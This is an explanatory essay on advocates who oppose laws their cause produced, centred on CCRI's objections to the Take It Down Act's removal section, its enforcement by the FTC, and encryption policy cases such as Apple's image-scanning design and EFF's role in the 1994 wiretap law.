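# When early safety advocates reject the regulation their cause produces

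## What does it mean for advocates to reject the law their cause produced?

People who campaign for a new law sometimes end up opposing the law that legislators write. A recent American case concerns non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning real or fabricated sexual images of a person published without that person's consent. In 2013 Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who is now president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for victims, drafted a model statute to criminalize such publication. Her article *'Revenge Porn' Reform* describes how that text became the template for a 2016 federal bill and many state laws. The criminal section of the Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, descends from the same text. But the act also requires websites and apps to remove a reported image within 48 hours, a requirement that was not in the federal bills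 CCRI had backed for years. In the podcast *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (DiResta, Franks and colleagues, 2025), released about two weeks before President Trump signed the act, Franks welcomed the criminal section and called the removal section a "poison pill".

Franks and CCRI are originating advocates, meaning people or groups who publicly define a problem and propose a legal remedy before it has broad political support. When CCRI began, only three states had criminal laws that covered the offence. The pattern appears when such advocates get a law on their subject, find that it differs from what they proposed, and oppose it.

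Advocates who oppose a law their cause produced may reject only part of it. Franks had spent more than a decade asking for the criminal section, and she supported the law's aim and some of its provisions while opposing another. Describing her as a founder who turned against her own cause would be inaccurate. Studying any such case involves finding out how much of the law the advocates rejected.

### From a draft to an enforced law

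A model statute is a complete legal text that someone outside a legislature writes for legislators to copy. Some come from official bodies, such as the Uniform Law Commission, which recommends that every state enact its *Uniform Civil Remedies for Unauthorized Disclosure of Intimate Images Act* (2018). CCRI's short model came from campaigners. Under the text in Franks (2021), *Drafting an Effective "Revenge Porn" Law*, a person commits the offence by knowingly disclosing, or threatening to disclose, a sexual image of someone identifiable, while knowing of or recklessly disregarding the risk that the person shown has not consented. The model exempts images of voluntary exposure in public or commercial settings and disclosures in the public interest, and it places no duty on websites.

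Legislatures don't have to follow the model laws that advocates propose. By October 2021, 48 states had criminal laws on nonconsensual intimate imagery. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative had advised the drafters in most of those states, but Franks notes that the final versions "do not necessarily reflect" its recommendations.

In Congress, a draft first needs a sponsor, because only members may introduce bills. CCRI began working with Representative Jackie Speier's office in 2013, but her bill, the Intimate Privacy Protection Act, did not appear until July 2016. Before introducing a bill, members and their staff usually consult the lawyers of their chamber's Legislative Counsel, who help write proposals in statutory language, so the advocates' wording may change before anyone else in Congress has read it.

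The bill then goes to a committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair decides which ones get attention. That choice depends partly on salience, or how much voters and politicians notice and care about an issue. NCII became much more salient when AI tools made fabricated images easy to produce. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, said on the podcast that the problem stopped feeling distant to the public once stories about it came out of schools.

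A committee that wants to advance a bill holds a markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments. An amendment can replace the entire text, so a bill can leave committee with its original title and number but almost none of what its first advocates wrote.

Advocates have little chance to change a bill on the House floor. Most bills that get there go through "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, requires a two-thirds vote and prohibits floor amendments. A campaigner who objects to a single clause therefore cannot get a member to strike it at that stage. The Senate's rules are looser, and senators can usually offer amendments unrelated to the bill's subject.

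That looseness helps explain a common shortcut, which is to attach a bill to a larger one that leaders want to pass anyway. The attached bill's chances then depend on the larger one. The SHIELD Act, a later version of Speier's bill, passed the House in 2021 as part of a renewal of the Violence Against Women Act. The Take It Down Act was included in a stopgap spending bill in December 2024, but was dropped when Elon Musk and Donald Trump forced a much thinner package. Conner pointed out that the cuts were not aimed at NCII in particular, since they also removed money for pediatric cancer research.

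Both chambers must pass identical text before the president signs or vetoes it. When members vote on that final text, those who like one section and dislike another must vote yes or no on both.

Federal prosecutors bring the criminal cases under the Take It Down Act, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which normally polices unfair and deceptive business practices, enforces the removal rule.

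### Drift and its three directions

Drift is the difference between the mechanism the original advocates proposed and the mechanism in the resulting bill or law. It doesn't measure changes in aims, because aims rarely change. Sponsors of a badly altered bill will still sincerely say that it protects the same victims. Drift can also improve a law, since advocates can propose poor laws and a committee can make them better.

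Suppose the clients of a charity for stalking victims keep finding Bluetooth trackers, the kind people attach to their keys, hidden in their cars. The charity drafts a Tracker Alert Act, whose only rule is that manufacturers must build trackers so that a person's phone shows a warning when someone else's tracker has travelled with them for an hour.

In one version of events, Congress widens the bill beyond its target. A committee substitute extends the rule to every service through which one person can learn another's location, including messaging apps on which friends send each other a map pin. Many of those apps use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so the service cannot tell a welcome pin from an unwelcome one without breaking or bypassing its own encryption. The charity's clients use those apps to plan how to leave violent partners, so the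 charity now has reason to fight a bill that it wrote.

Congress may also weaken the proposal, so that the law does less than the charity asked. Manufacturers complain about the cost of automatic warnings, so the committee instead adopts a rule like notice and takedown, under which a platform must remove material after someone reports it. A manufacturer would have to disable a tracker within 30 days of a victim's report. But victims can report a tracker only after finding it, and the warning was meant to help them find it.

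The last possibility is that the bill is traded: it passes at the price of something else the advocates value. Here the one-hour rule survives word for word. To win votes, though, the sponsor accepts preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same matter. Two states had let victims sue manufacturers, and those suits now end. The charity has everything it asked for and may still be worse off. (The Take It Down Act involved no such price; the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025) notes that it has no preemption clause, so state laws continue alongside it.)

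Real texts are rarely that simple, because a single change can both widen a bill and weaken it. Suppose the committee replaces the warning rule with a duty of care, a legal obligation on a service to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to its users. That duty covers harms the charity never mentioned, but it no longer guarantees the warning. Franks's guide similarly criticizes state NCII laws for applying narrowly and imposing burdensome requirements, as well as for constitutional defects.

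### Two other things political scientists call drift

Drift, usually called policy drift, already has a settled meaning in the study of institutions. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) defines it as what happens when people deliberately keep a policy unchanged while its surroundings shift and alter its effects. Its example is the US minimum wage, which is not linked to inflation and so loses value as prices rise unless Congress acts. People who want a lower real wage need only block the update. It would also be policy drift if the Tracker Alert Act passed exactly as the charity wrote it, stalkers then switched from trackers to phone apps, and manufacturers lobbied against any revision. The advocates would object to the law only because it was out of date.

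Hacker and colleagues describe a process they call conversion, in which people redirect an existing law to purposes beyond its original intent. For example, Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts, but corporations persuaded federal courts that union organizing was also "in restraint of trade".

Bureaucratic drift is the gap between what legislators meant and what an agency does with the law. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast set out the theory in 1987 as a principal–agent problem, in which Congress and the president delegate a task to officials who have preferences of their own. For example, it would be drift if an agency let manufacturers switch off the tracker warning in rental cars against Congress's clear wishes.

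So the drift that can turn advocates against a bill happens earlier than either of these, while the text is still open, and it separates legislators from campaigners. The distinction blurs when advocates oppose a text because of what they expect an agency to do with it. Franks feared that a politicized FTC would use the removal rule selectively. She also found it odd that the act let the commission pursue nonprofits, which fall outside its usual remit, when she could think of none among the worst distributors of NCII. Her complaint was about the statute's wording, but much of its force came from how she expected the FTC to enforce it.

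### Five questions for every case

Stories about disillusioned founders are easy to tell and hard to compare. Five questions make the comparison possible.

1. Who counts as an originating advocate? The answer has to include every group that meets the definition, whatever side it later took.
2. What did they first ask for? A draft, a model statute or testimony from the time is better evidence than anyone's later account of what they had wanted.
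3. What did the final text do? This is where drift shows, as widening, weakening or trading, or does not show at all.
4. Did they oppose all of it or part of it?
5. What happened next? Legislators may have removed the provision, or let the bill die, or passed it unchanged.

The first step is to decide who counts as an originator of the cause, because that choice can easily determine whether the originators appear to have rejected the resulting law. The Take It Down Act is an example.

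CCRI fits the pattern of advocates rejecting the law their cause produced, but the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) does not. On the day the House passed the act, CCRI called the removal provision "highly susceptible to misuse", according to Gizmodo's *Activists Warn Newly Passed Bill to Combat Deepfakes Will Cause Online Chaos*. NNEDV's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law* treats a federal removal process as a gain for survivors and says NNEDV had long advocated swift takedown. It says CCRI had advocated this too, which complicates the simplest version of the CCRI story. An organisation can want images to come down quickly and still think a particular removal rule is a bad one.

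A third candidate is the family of Elliston Berry. Senator Ted Cruz, the bill's author, said that Berry and her mother inspired it, according to the Free Speech Center's *Take It Down Act addressing nonconsensual deepfakes and revenge porn passes*. Someone had made an AI-generated sexual image of Berry when she was 14, and the two visited Cruz's office after Snapchat had refused for nearly a year to remove it. The 48-hour rule is hardly drift from their grievance, because it addresses the problem they had. By then nearly every state had a criminal law on authentic images, so the family came late to CCRI's cause. But many states still had no protection against fabricated images, and the family has a fair claim to be early on that narrower problem.

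Even for a single advocate, there can be more than one baseline for judging the law. According to GW Law's profile of Franks, she was also the reporter for the Uniform Law Commission's 2018 act, which concerns civil remedies for victims. The Take It Down Act looks broader than the 2013 criminal model but weaker than the 2018 civil act, because it gives victims no express right to sue. However, a separate federal statute had already let victims sue over authentic images since 2022.

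A writer who looks for a founder who turned against the law will usually find one. The writer can guard against this by listing the groups that qualify as early advocates, with dates, before checking where each one ended up.

### The AI safety advocates

In artificial intelligence, the originating advocates are the researchers, nonprofit groups and funders who argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that governments should act before one happens. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and company executives signed it. These AI safety advocates mostly want laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They have asked that developers test their models for safety, publish safety plans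 and promptly report serious incidents.

These advocates focus on catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control. They worry, for example, about a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Bills set different thresholds for catastrophic risk. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

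Deciding who started the cause is as awkward here as it was for NCII. Other researchers were warning about biased facial recognition and hiring software well before 2023, and they asked for audits and civil rights enforcement. A law on biased hiring software that left out catastrophic risk would disappoint the Center for AI Safety but give those researchers roughly what they had asked for.

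## Why did the authors of the model law on intimate images oppose part of the Take It Down Act?

CCRI grew out of Holly Jacobs's failure to get help. In 2012 Jacobs, a graduate student in Miami, was finding her intimate photos on porn sites. She had shared them with a former partner, who was also sending them to her relatives and students. Lawyers and police officers told her that this was not a crime. She came across a law review article in which Mary Anne Franks mentioned "revenge porn", and she took a three-ring binder of evidence to Franks's office. In Nixon Peabody's interview *Cyber Civil Rights Initiative* (2026), Franks recalls Jacobs saying that if this really was legal, she wanted help making it illegal. Franks introduced her to Danielle Citron, a law professor who had written an essay called "Cyber Civil Rights", and they formed the organization the next year.

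Jacobs had two problems. The man posting the images was breaking no law that anyone would enforce, and the websites that carried them ignored her. Franks says Jacobs would search her own name in the morning, find her picture on perhaps 500 sites, send each a takedown notice, and find 500 more the next day. The Take It Down Act has a section for each problem, but the group Jacobs founded supported only one of those sections.

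CCRI had focused its legislative work on criminal law. Franks had never drafted a bill before she wrote the model statute, and when she posted the idea on a legal blog in 2013, commenters told her that she hated free speech and wanted to protect women who had made bad choices. In UVA Law's *History of CCRI*, a conversation recorded for the group's tenth anniversary, she says she is glad of the early criticism because it left CCRI "battle tested." She refined the draft and still held that the First Amendment allows a narrow privacy law. Technology companies told CCRI that they were too busy with child abuse material, which they called the serious issue.

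For a decade, when people said its law would censor the internet, CCRI always answered that the law was narrow. That persuaded state legislatures, and all 50 states now have a law on the subject, but it did not persuade Congress. The SHIELD Act replaced the Intimate Privacy Protection Act of 2016, and Franks told DiResta and colleagues that members introduced some version almost every year and that it usually came close to passing. The American Civil Liberties Union and similar groups objected in some years, and Republicans objected in others. When CCRI promoted a provision on fabricated images, most of the resistance came from Republicans, who suspected an attempt to police misinformation.

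The Take It Down Act started with different people. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) traces it to October 2023, when classmates of two high school students used "nudify" tools to turn clothed photos from the girls' social media profiles into fake nudes. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill in 2024, and at a hearing that June the students' families asked for a federal law. Techdirt's reprint of Miers's essay adds that Senator Cory Booker held up the bill and negotiated a few modest changes after a backlash that included pressure from victims' families.

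The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 13 February 2025. The Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes* (2025) shows Representative Bilirakis moving to suspend the rules in the House on 28 April. The House passed the bill 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. CCRI had already said publicly that it could not support the bill as a whole, as Techdirt's *Congress Moving Forward On Unconstitutional Take It Down Act* reported.

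### One act with two standards

The two halves of the law use much the same vocabulary but set very different tests for an image. The comparison below follows the text of U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

| | Criminal section | Removal section |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Anyone who knowingly publishes such an image online, or threatens to | Sites and apps that mainly host users' posts, and sites whose regular business includes publishing NCII |
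| Test of consent | For an authentic image of an adult, the publisher knew or should have known that the person expected privacy. For a forgery, the person did not consent | The person's signed statement of a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual |
| Public concern or commercial setting | No offence against an adult if the image is a matter of public concern, or if the person exposed themselves voluntarily in a public or commercial setting | No matching condition |
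| Harm | For adults, the publisher intended harm or caused it | No matching condition |
| Exceptions | Police work, court filings, medicine, reporting abuse, helping the victim, and images of the publisher | None listed |
| Who decides | A court | The platform, within 48 hours |

The criminal section largely follows CCRI's model. It adds a requirement of harm, but psychological harm counts, so the requirement is easy to meet. Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to one person, does not establish consent to publication. This rule rejects the reasoning of people who had told Jacobs she should never have given anyone the pictures. The section also uses CCRI's preferred term "digital forgery" instead of "deepfake". A convicted publisher faces up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor, and the court must order restitution. Franks called these provisions better than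 most state laws.

The drift happened in the removal section and is a case of widening, because the section puts a new duty on a new set of people and defines what it covers more loosely. A removal request must be in writing and include a physical or electronic signature, enough information to locate the image, a brief statement of good-faith belief, and contact details. A platform that receives a valid request has 48 hours to take the image down and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies". The act protects a platform from lawsuits over good-faith removals when the circumstances make unlawful publication apparent, even if the image later proves lawful. It has no equivalent protection for a platform that looks into a request and decides to leave the image up.

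### CCRI's objections

Franks mainly objects that the act defines what platforms must remove differently from what is criminal. Suppose someone posts a sexual photo of a mayor in bed with a contractor who has just won a city tender. A prosecutor would struggle because the photo is plausibly a matter of public concern. The mayor can still demand its removal, and the removal section gives the platform no public-interest ground for refusing. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* quotes a February 2025 letter to senators in which a coalition of civil liberties groups made the same point and also mentioned commercial pornography. The gap for pornography is smaller in the act's text, because a performer who agreed to publication has no valid request to make. The danger to lawful pornography comes from false requests.

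On Franks's reading, the Take It Down Act may not require platforms to remove deepfakes, even though its full title contains the word. The removal section applies to an "intimate visual depiction" and never mentions forgeries. That phrase comes from the 2022 statute that lets victims sue, which Franks says refers to authentic images. If she is right, the person who faked a picture of a girl in Elliston Berry's position could go to prison, but the girl would have no federal right to get the picture taken down.

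The act's wording also supports the opposite reading. It defines a digital forgery as "any intimate visual depiction" of an identifiable person that someone made with software, which suggests that forgeries are a kind of intimate visual depiction and that a rule about all such depictions covers them. The National Association of Attorneys General thinks courts could go either way on the same question under the 2022 statute. The drafters could have resolved the ambiguity by adding three or four words.

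The Take It Down Act has no penalty for lying in a takedown request. Franks pointed out that under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law under which platforms take down copyrighted material, a notice includes an attestation under penalty of perjury, and a sender who knowingly lies can be liable. Someone whose post is removed can also file a counter-notice, after which the copyright owner has to go to court to keep the material down. The Take It Down Act has none of these safeguards, and Franks adds that it doesn't require complainants to provide evidence that they are the person in the picture.

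The copyright system has a poor reputation even with its safeguards. In a letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), the coalition says people routinely use copyright notices to silence lawful criticism, and it predicts that a weaker system would do at least as much damage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, expects platforms to rely on automated filters that also catch news reports and commentary. It also warned about the act's effect on encrypted services.

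There is a reasonable argument for leaving out the perjury clause. Adam Conner, who once worked on content moderation at Facebook, said on the podcast that platforms have to balance how much they demand from people reporting something humiliating. A frightened 15-year-old may give up at a form that threatens prosecution. But this argument doesn't explain the lack of a counter-notice, which would add no burden for the victim at the time of reporting.

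Franks was also uneasy about the FTC's new power over nonprofits. She later gave the example of Wikipedia, a harmless site that she thought bad-faith requests could cripple. This objection is weaker than the others, because an image hurts the person in it just as much when a nonprofit hosts it. Its strength depends on how far one trusts the FTC. Franks feared that the commission would enforce the rule selectively and lack the money to use it well. Trump had encouraged the fear of selective enforcement by telling Congress that he planned to use the bill on his own behalf.

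The act's criminal section, which CCRI wanted, exempts a person who publishes an intimate depiction "of himself or herself". Franks assumes that the drafters were protecting teenagers who post selfies. But the exemption isn't limited to images that show only the publisher, so a man who films himself having sex with his girlfriend and uploads the video can argue that it covers him. CCRI repeatedly raised this with the sponsors, who left the exemption in.

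The removal section would still help that girlfriend. It has none of the criminal section's exceptions, including this one, so she can have the video taken down even if nobody can prosecute the man who posted it. Franks didn't mention this in her February interview. Without the exceptions, platforms have no public-interest defense, but the half of the law that most victims will use also avoids a bad loophole.

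Another of her objections in that interview looks mistaken. She said the act covers only sites built on user-generated content, so a site whose owner personally selects abusive images would escape. But the statute also covers services that publish, curate or host NCII in the regular course of business, and the exemption for sites with preselected content expressly does not apply to them.

Her deeper reason for opposing the removal section was that she thought it would endanger the criminal one. She told the podcast that she called it a poison pill "because I support the criminal provision so much". She thought the removal section was overbroad and vague under the First Amendment, and that it would tie a nonpartisan issue to a political fight. She also worried about victims, because the act promises them a remedy that she doubted anyone knew how to deliver.

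The constitutional part of that worry is weaker than the phrase "poison pill" suggests. The act has a severability clause, so a court can strike down the removal section and leave the criminal offence standing. Franks hoped for something like this, and said it would be a good thing if a coalition of technology groups asked for an injunction soon after the signing. The clause doesn't address the other part of the worry, that the public will associate helping victims with policing speech.

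### A false report, hour by hour

An example makes the dispute about safeguards easier to judge. Suppose a photographer posts a nude portrait to a small online forum for art photography. The model was paid and signed a release. The photographer's former business partner, angry about money, decides to get the picture taken down.

At 6 p.m. on Friday he opens the forum's removal form. He types the model's name as an electronic signature, pastes in the link, writes one sentence saying she never agreed to publication, and gives an email address he created that afternoon. The request now contains everything the act lists, so the 48-hour deadline for removal starts.

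The forum's only moderator first sees the request at 9 a.m. on Saturday, in hour 15, when she checks the queue. She can confirm that the picture is a nude and that the woman's face is visible, but she cannot tell from it whether the woman consented. She writes to the address on the form and gets a prompt, upset reply from the former partner, who is still posing as the model. She also messages the photographer, though the act does not require it, but he is traveling and does not reply.

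By Sunday morning, around hour 40, she has to choose. If she takes the picture down, the act's good-faith provision will probably protect the forum from the photographer. If she leaves it up and the report turns out to be true, the forum faces a civil penalty that Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts at $53,088 per violation. The picture earns the forum nothing, so she removes it, searches for identical copies, and deletes the two she finds in other members' threads.

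The deadline passes at 6 p.m. On Monday the photographer returns and sends her the signed release. The moderator may restore the picture, but the act does not require her to, and it sets no procedure or deadline for doing so. If she restores it, the former partner can complain to the FTC that the forum ignored a victim. He faces no penalty under the removal section for lying. *Reminder*, a notice from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, notes that the law has no provisions for handling erroneous or fraudulent requests.

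The moderator did have some protection. The duty applies only to a "valid" request, and the FTC can act only on a failure to "reasonably comply", so a forum that had good reason to doubt a request and refused it would have a defense. But the forum would have to make that defense to a federal agency, probably through a lawyer, over one photograph. Becca Branum of CDT predicted on the podcast that platforms would decide such cases based on cost.

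Suppose the report had been genuine, and the woman had learned on Friday that a stranger had posted her picture. The moderator would have had the same doubts over the weekend, and the picture would have been gone by Sunday morning. Jacobs, by contrast, pleaded with websites for months. The lack of checks that let the former partner win also makes the process quick for a genuine victim, so whether to require checks depends heavily on how many requests are false, which nobody knew when Congress voted.

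### Why other victims' groups wanted the removal section

Most organizations that work with victims disagreed with CCRI. RAINN, the largest American organization against sexual violence, backed the bill from its introduction and called it a historic win for survivors on the day it passed (RAINN, 2025). The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) praised the 48-hour rule from the start, in statements collected by the Office of Senator Capito (2024). By April 2025, the bill had more than 120 endorsers, including technology companies and law enforcement, according to NCOSE's *U.S. House Must Pass TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

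Their case begins with what victims want. Conner told the podcast that many don't want to go to court and some just want the picture taken down. A prosecution requires an identifiable culprit, a willing prosecutor and a victim prepared to let strangers examine the images as evidence. It may end in a conviction a year later with copies still online. A criminal law that punished the person who faked Elliston Berry's picture would have left Snapchat free to keep ignoring her family.

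The National Association of Attorneys General notes that states often cannot force removals either, because the sites are in another state or country, while the FTC has a wider reach. Some critics agreed with the bill's aim. Branum said that CDT had wanted to support a removal rule, that it was an "extraordinarily powerful" tool for the person in the image, and that Congress could have written a constitutional version. She called the bill a heartbreaker. Conner shared the worries about abuse but still thought the law would clearly get real NCII taken down, including from the small sites that cause much of the trouble.

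He also said that members of Congress had listened to victims for years and had heard an objection to every remedy. He thought they were willing to risk passing a rule that might fail in court because they felt powerless when they told a victim that they could not order a picture removed.

I think this case strongly supports having a removal rule but only weakly supports this one. It doesn't justify denying platforms a public-interest ground for refusing, or denying people whose lawful posts are removed a way to object. CCRI and CDT drew different conclusions from those gaps. CDT's coalition asked senators to amend the section. Franks wanted it deleted and would have preferred to change Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Changing Section 230 is a bigger reform and much harder to pass, and a supporter of the section could fairly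 reply that victims would have waited a long time for it.

Two AI policy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode, also organized support for the bill. Both campaign for laws on frontier AI. After the Senate vote, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen of Encode wrote an article that called the bill progress on an urgent problem, and the National Association of Attorneys General cites them for the view that Congress has more to do. Supporters' next goal was the DEFIANCE Act, which would give victims of fabricated images a federal right to sue. The AI groups, which came to the issue through deepfakes, had campaigned for a bill that the original model law's drafters could not endorse.

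### Enforcement since May 2026

The criminal section took effect when Trump signed the act. Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal rule, which the FTC began enforcing on 19 May 2026. About a week earlier, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sent reminders to more than a dozen companies. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) names Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X among them. On 19 May the FTC (2026) also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid removal requests or have no process for making them.

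The commission sent its first warnings on 20 May to 12 "nudify" websites, which it did not name publicly. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) reports the commission's allegation that the sites gave people no way to request removal. The FTC published a template of the letter, which came from the director of its consumer protection bureau. A warning letter carries no fine, but Ferguson said that platforms that did not comply would face the consequences.

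At least one large platform, X, has introduced reporting tools to comply with the 48-hour process, according to The Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced*. RAINN's *One Year After the Take It Down Act* describes a guide that links to each major platform's form, so that survivors can start the 48-hour clock without searching through help pages. In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for people whose 48 hours have passed without a response, and it scheduled a session for librarians in December, *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026).

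NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* also reports the first seizures of web domains under the act. NCOSE, which had briefed the FTC on enforcement before the deadline, counts them as proof that the law is working. The criminal section provides for forfeiture of property and the removal section does not, so these seizures probably rest on the half of the act that CCRI had asked for.

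The FTC's guidance to platforms already goes a little further than the act, which requires only reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) reports that the FTC advises platforms to keep tools that help prevent people from uploading a removed image again. Preventing re-uploads generally means scanning what users post, which is the automated filtering that CDT's coalition expected the law to encourage. It may also be the most useful thing a platform can do for a victim like Jacobs, who kept finding new copies.

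Some of CCRI's predictions can now be checked against this record, and the clearest result contradicts CCRI. Franks feared that the removal rule would not cover deepfakes. In an FTC video, Ferguson tells parents that they can demand removal "whether the images are real or fake", and the commission takes the same view in its guidance. A court could still adopt Franks's reading if a platform challenged a penalty, but for now platforms have to assume that the rule covers forgeries. The letters to the nudify sites also weaken her claim that the act does not reach deepfake sites.

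Nothing the FTC did in those first weeks bore out her prediction of politically selective enforcement. Its reminders went to X, whose owner she had expected to escape scrutiny, and its warnings went to the kind of small operator she considered the worst offender. This is only mild evidence against her prediction, because letters take little effort to send. The test will be which companies the commission fines, and whether any of them is a nonprofit or a critic of the president.

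Franks had also thought that technology groups might quickly win an injunction, but the removal section took effect on schedule after the year of preparation.

Her most serious forecast was that false reports would flood the system, platforms would delete lawful material to be safe, and genuine requests would get lost. Testing that forecast would require data on how many requests platforms receive and reject, how fast they act, and how often the posts they remove are lawful. The act doesn't require platforms to publish any of this, or even to tell users why a post was removed. Copyright takedowns were once easier to study because some companies sent their notices to a public archive called the Lumen database. Renée DiResta, who hosted the podcast, recalled that X stopped contributing after reporters used the archive to show that X was removing posts at the Indian government's request.

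Testing the supporters' main prediction, that images will come down faster, requires the same figures. The FTC's complaint site will collect cases in which a platform missed the deadline, and the commission can publish a count. The commission will learn much less about cases like the photographer's in the example above, because the site doesn't take complaints about platforms that removed the wrong image.

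## Who turned against laws that would reach into encrypted messages?

The Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule works only if a platform can see the reported image. Companies that run end-to-end encrypted messaging can't, and EFF warned that some might give up encryption to comply. The problem is worse with child sexual abuse material, because many governments want services to search for it without waiting for a report.

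In encryption policy, three cases may fit the same pattern as CCRI. EFF helped negotiate a 1994 wiretapping law that most civil liberties groups opposed. Two Princeton computer scientists, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, built a system for finding abuse images in encrypted messages and then warned against using it. The Kinderschutzbund, a German child protection association, objected to the part of an EU child-protection law that would have applied to private messages.

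### Searching a message that the company cannot read

An ordinary email provider can read its customers' messages. When a picture reaches the provider's server, software can compute its perceptual hash, a short code that summarizes how the picture looks. A resized copy gets the same code or a close one. The software compares the code with a list of codes for known abuse images, and the provider reports any match.

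With end-to-end encryption, the server has no key, so it handles only data that looks random, and a hash of that data reveals nothing about the picture. Kulshrestha and Mayer (2021), in *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, therefore call the usual matching method "not viable" on such services. A company required to find abuse images could keep a spare key or stop encrypting, but either would end end-to-end encryption. Otherwise, it would have to check the picture on the phone before the app encrypts it.

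In August 2021, Apple announced the best-known design for checking pictures on the phone. *New technology may bridge privacy debate on encrypted messaging* (Hua, 2021) explains the approach, which had five main steps.

1. The phone stores a list of hashes of known abuse images in a form that its owner cannot read.
2. When the owner is about to upload a photo to iCloud, Apple's storage service, the phone computes the photo's hash.
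3. The phone compares that hash with the list using a cryptographic method that hides the result from the phone itself, and it attaches a sealed record to the upload.
4. Apple's server can open the records only after an account has collected about 30 matches.
5. An employee looks at the matching pictures. If they show abuse, Apple closes the account and alerts the American clearinghouse for such reports, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

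Apple's system covered photos being uploaded to its cloud, not messages. But a messaging company could run the same check just before its app encrypts a picture. The encryption would still work, though someone other than the sender and recipient would learn what some messages contained.

### False matches in numbers

Suppose people send a billion pictures a day through a messaging service, and 1,000 of them are known abuse images. Scanning software catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags one innocent picture in 1,000. Each day it flags 900 abuse images and about a million innocent pictures, so fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct. If engineers cut the rate of wrong flags a thousandfold, the software would still flag about 1,000 innocent pictures a day, more than half of all the pictures it flags.

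If *p* is the share of pictures that are illegal, *s* the share of those that the software catches, and *f* the share of innocent pictures it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is one in a million, *f* has to be far smaller than one in a million before investigators can trust a flag.

Apple's threshold was meant to address false flags. If 100 million users each sent 10,000 pictures a year, the better software would falsely flag about one user in 100 at least once, or roughly a million people. If the company ignored accounts with fewer than three flags, that number would fall below 20. Apple set its threshold at 30 flags and put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year.

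This arithmetic holds only if errors are independent, and often they aren't. A parent who takes 40 nearly identical photos of a baby in the bath may trigger the same error 40 times. People can also cause errors on purpose. Within two weeks of Apple's announcement, researchers had made pairs of unrelated pictures with the same Apple hash. A threshold also lets through an offender who sends only two images.

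Offenders can also alter images to avoid a match, as *Stopping Online Child Porn Is a Worthy Goal* (2025) points out. New abuse images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, are even harder to detect because there is no list to check against. Software has to judge each picture or conversation, and its error rate is likely to be much closer to one in 1,000 than to one in a million.

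### EFF and the wiretap law of 1994

Starting in 1992, the FBI asked Congress to make phone companies build wiretap access into their digital networks. It said new technology was making court-approved surveillance difficult, and that it wanted to keep an ability it already had. EFF was then two years old. Its founders had first billed it as a "hacker defense fund" after police seized computers in a series of cases. Garfinkel (1994) reports in the Boston Globe article *Cyberspace confrontation* that EFF got most of the credit for killing the first bill.

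In 1994 Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Don Edwards, who had helped to block the FBI's proposals, concluded that some version would pass that year. They drafted a narrower bill and asked EFF to help. In the resulting statement, EFF (1994), policy director Jerry Berman said that EFF did not support the concept of such a law, but that if Congress had to pass one, it should look like this bill.

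EFF had gains to report. Police would now need a court order based on specific facts, instead of just a subpoena, to get records of whom a person had emailed. Phone companies could not reveal a caller's location under the loose standard that covered lists of dialed numbers. The duty to build in wiretap access did not cover the internet.

The US Congress's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), or CALEA, kept the exemption for online services. It also says that a carrier need not decrypt a customer's message unless the carrier supplied the encryption and can undo it. Providers of end-to-end encryption can't undo it, so this clause would protect them even if CALEA covered messaging apps. EFF may not deserve much credit for the clause, though. The government believed its own standard encryption system had solved the problem, and it dropped the idea of regulating encryption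 through CALEA.

The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) opposed the bill to the end, while EFF supported its passage. Some EFF members felt betrayed. Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's director, alleged that EFF dropped its objections when the phone companies dropped theirs, after Congress offered more than $500 million toward the companies' costs. Telecommunications companies had given EFF $155,000 in 1993, about 15 percent of its contributions. EFF's staff answered that a wiretap law was coming anyway and that they had made it less harmful.

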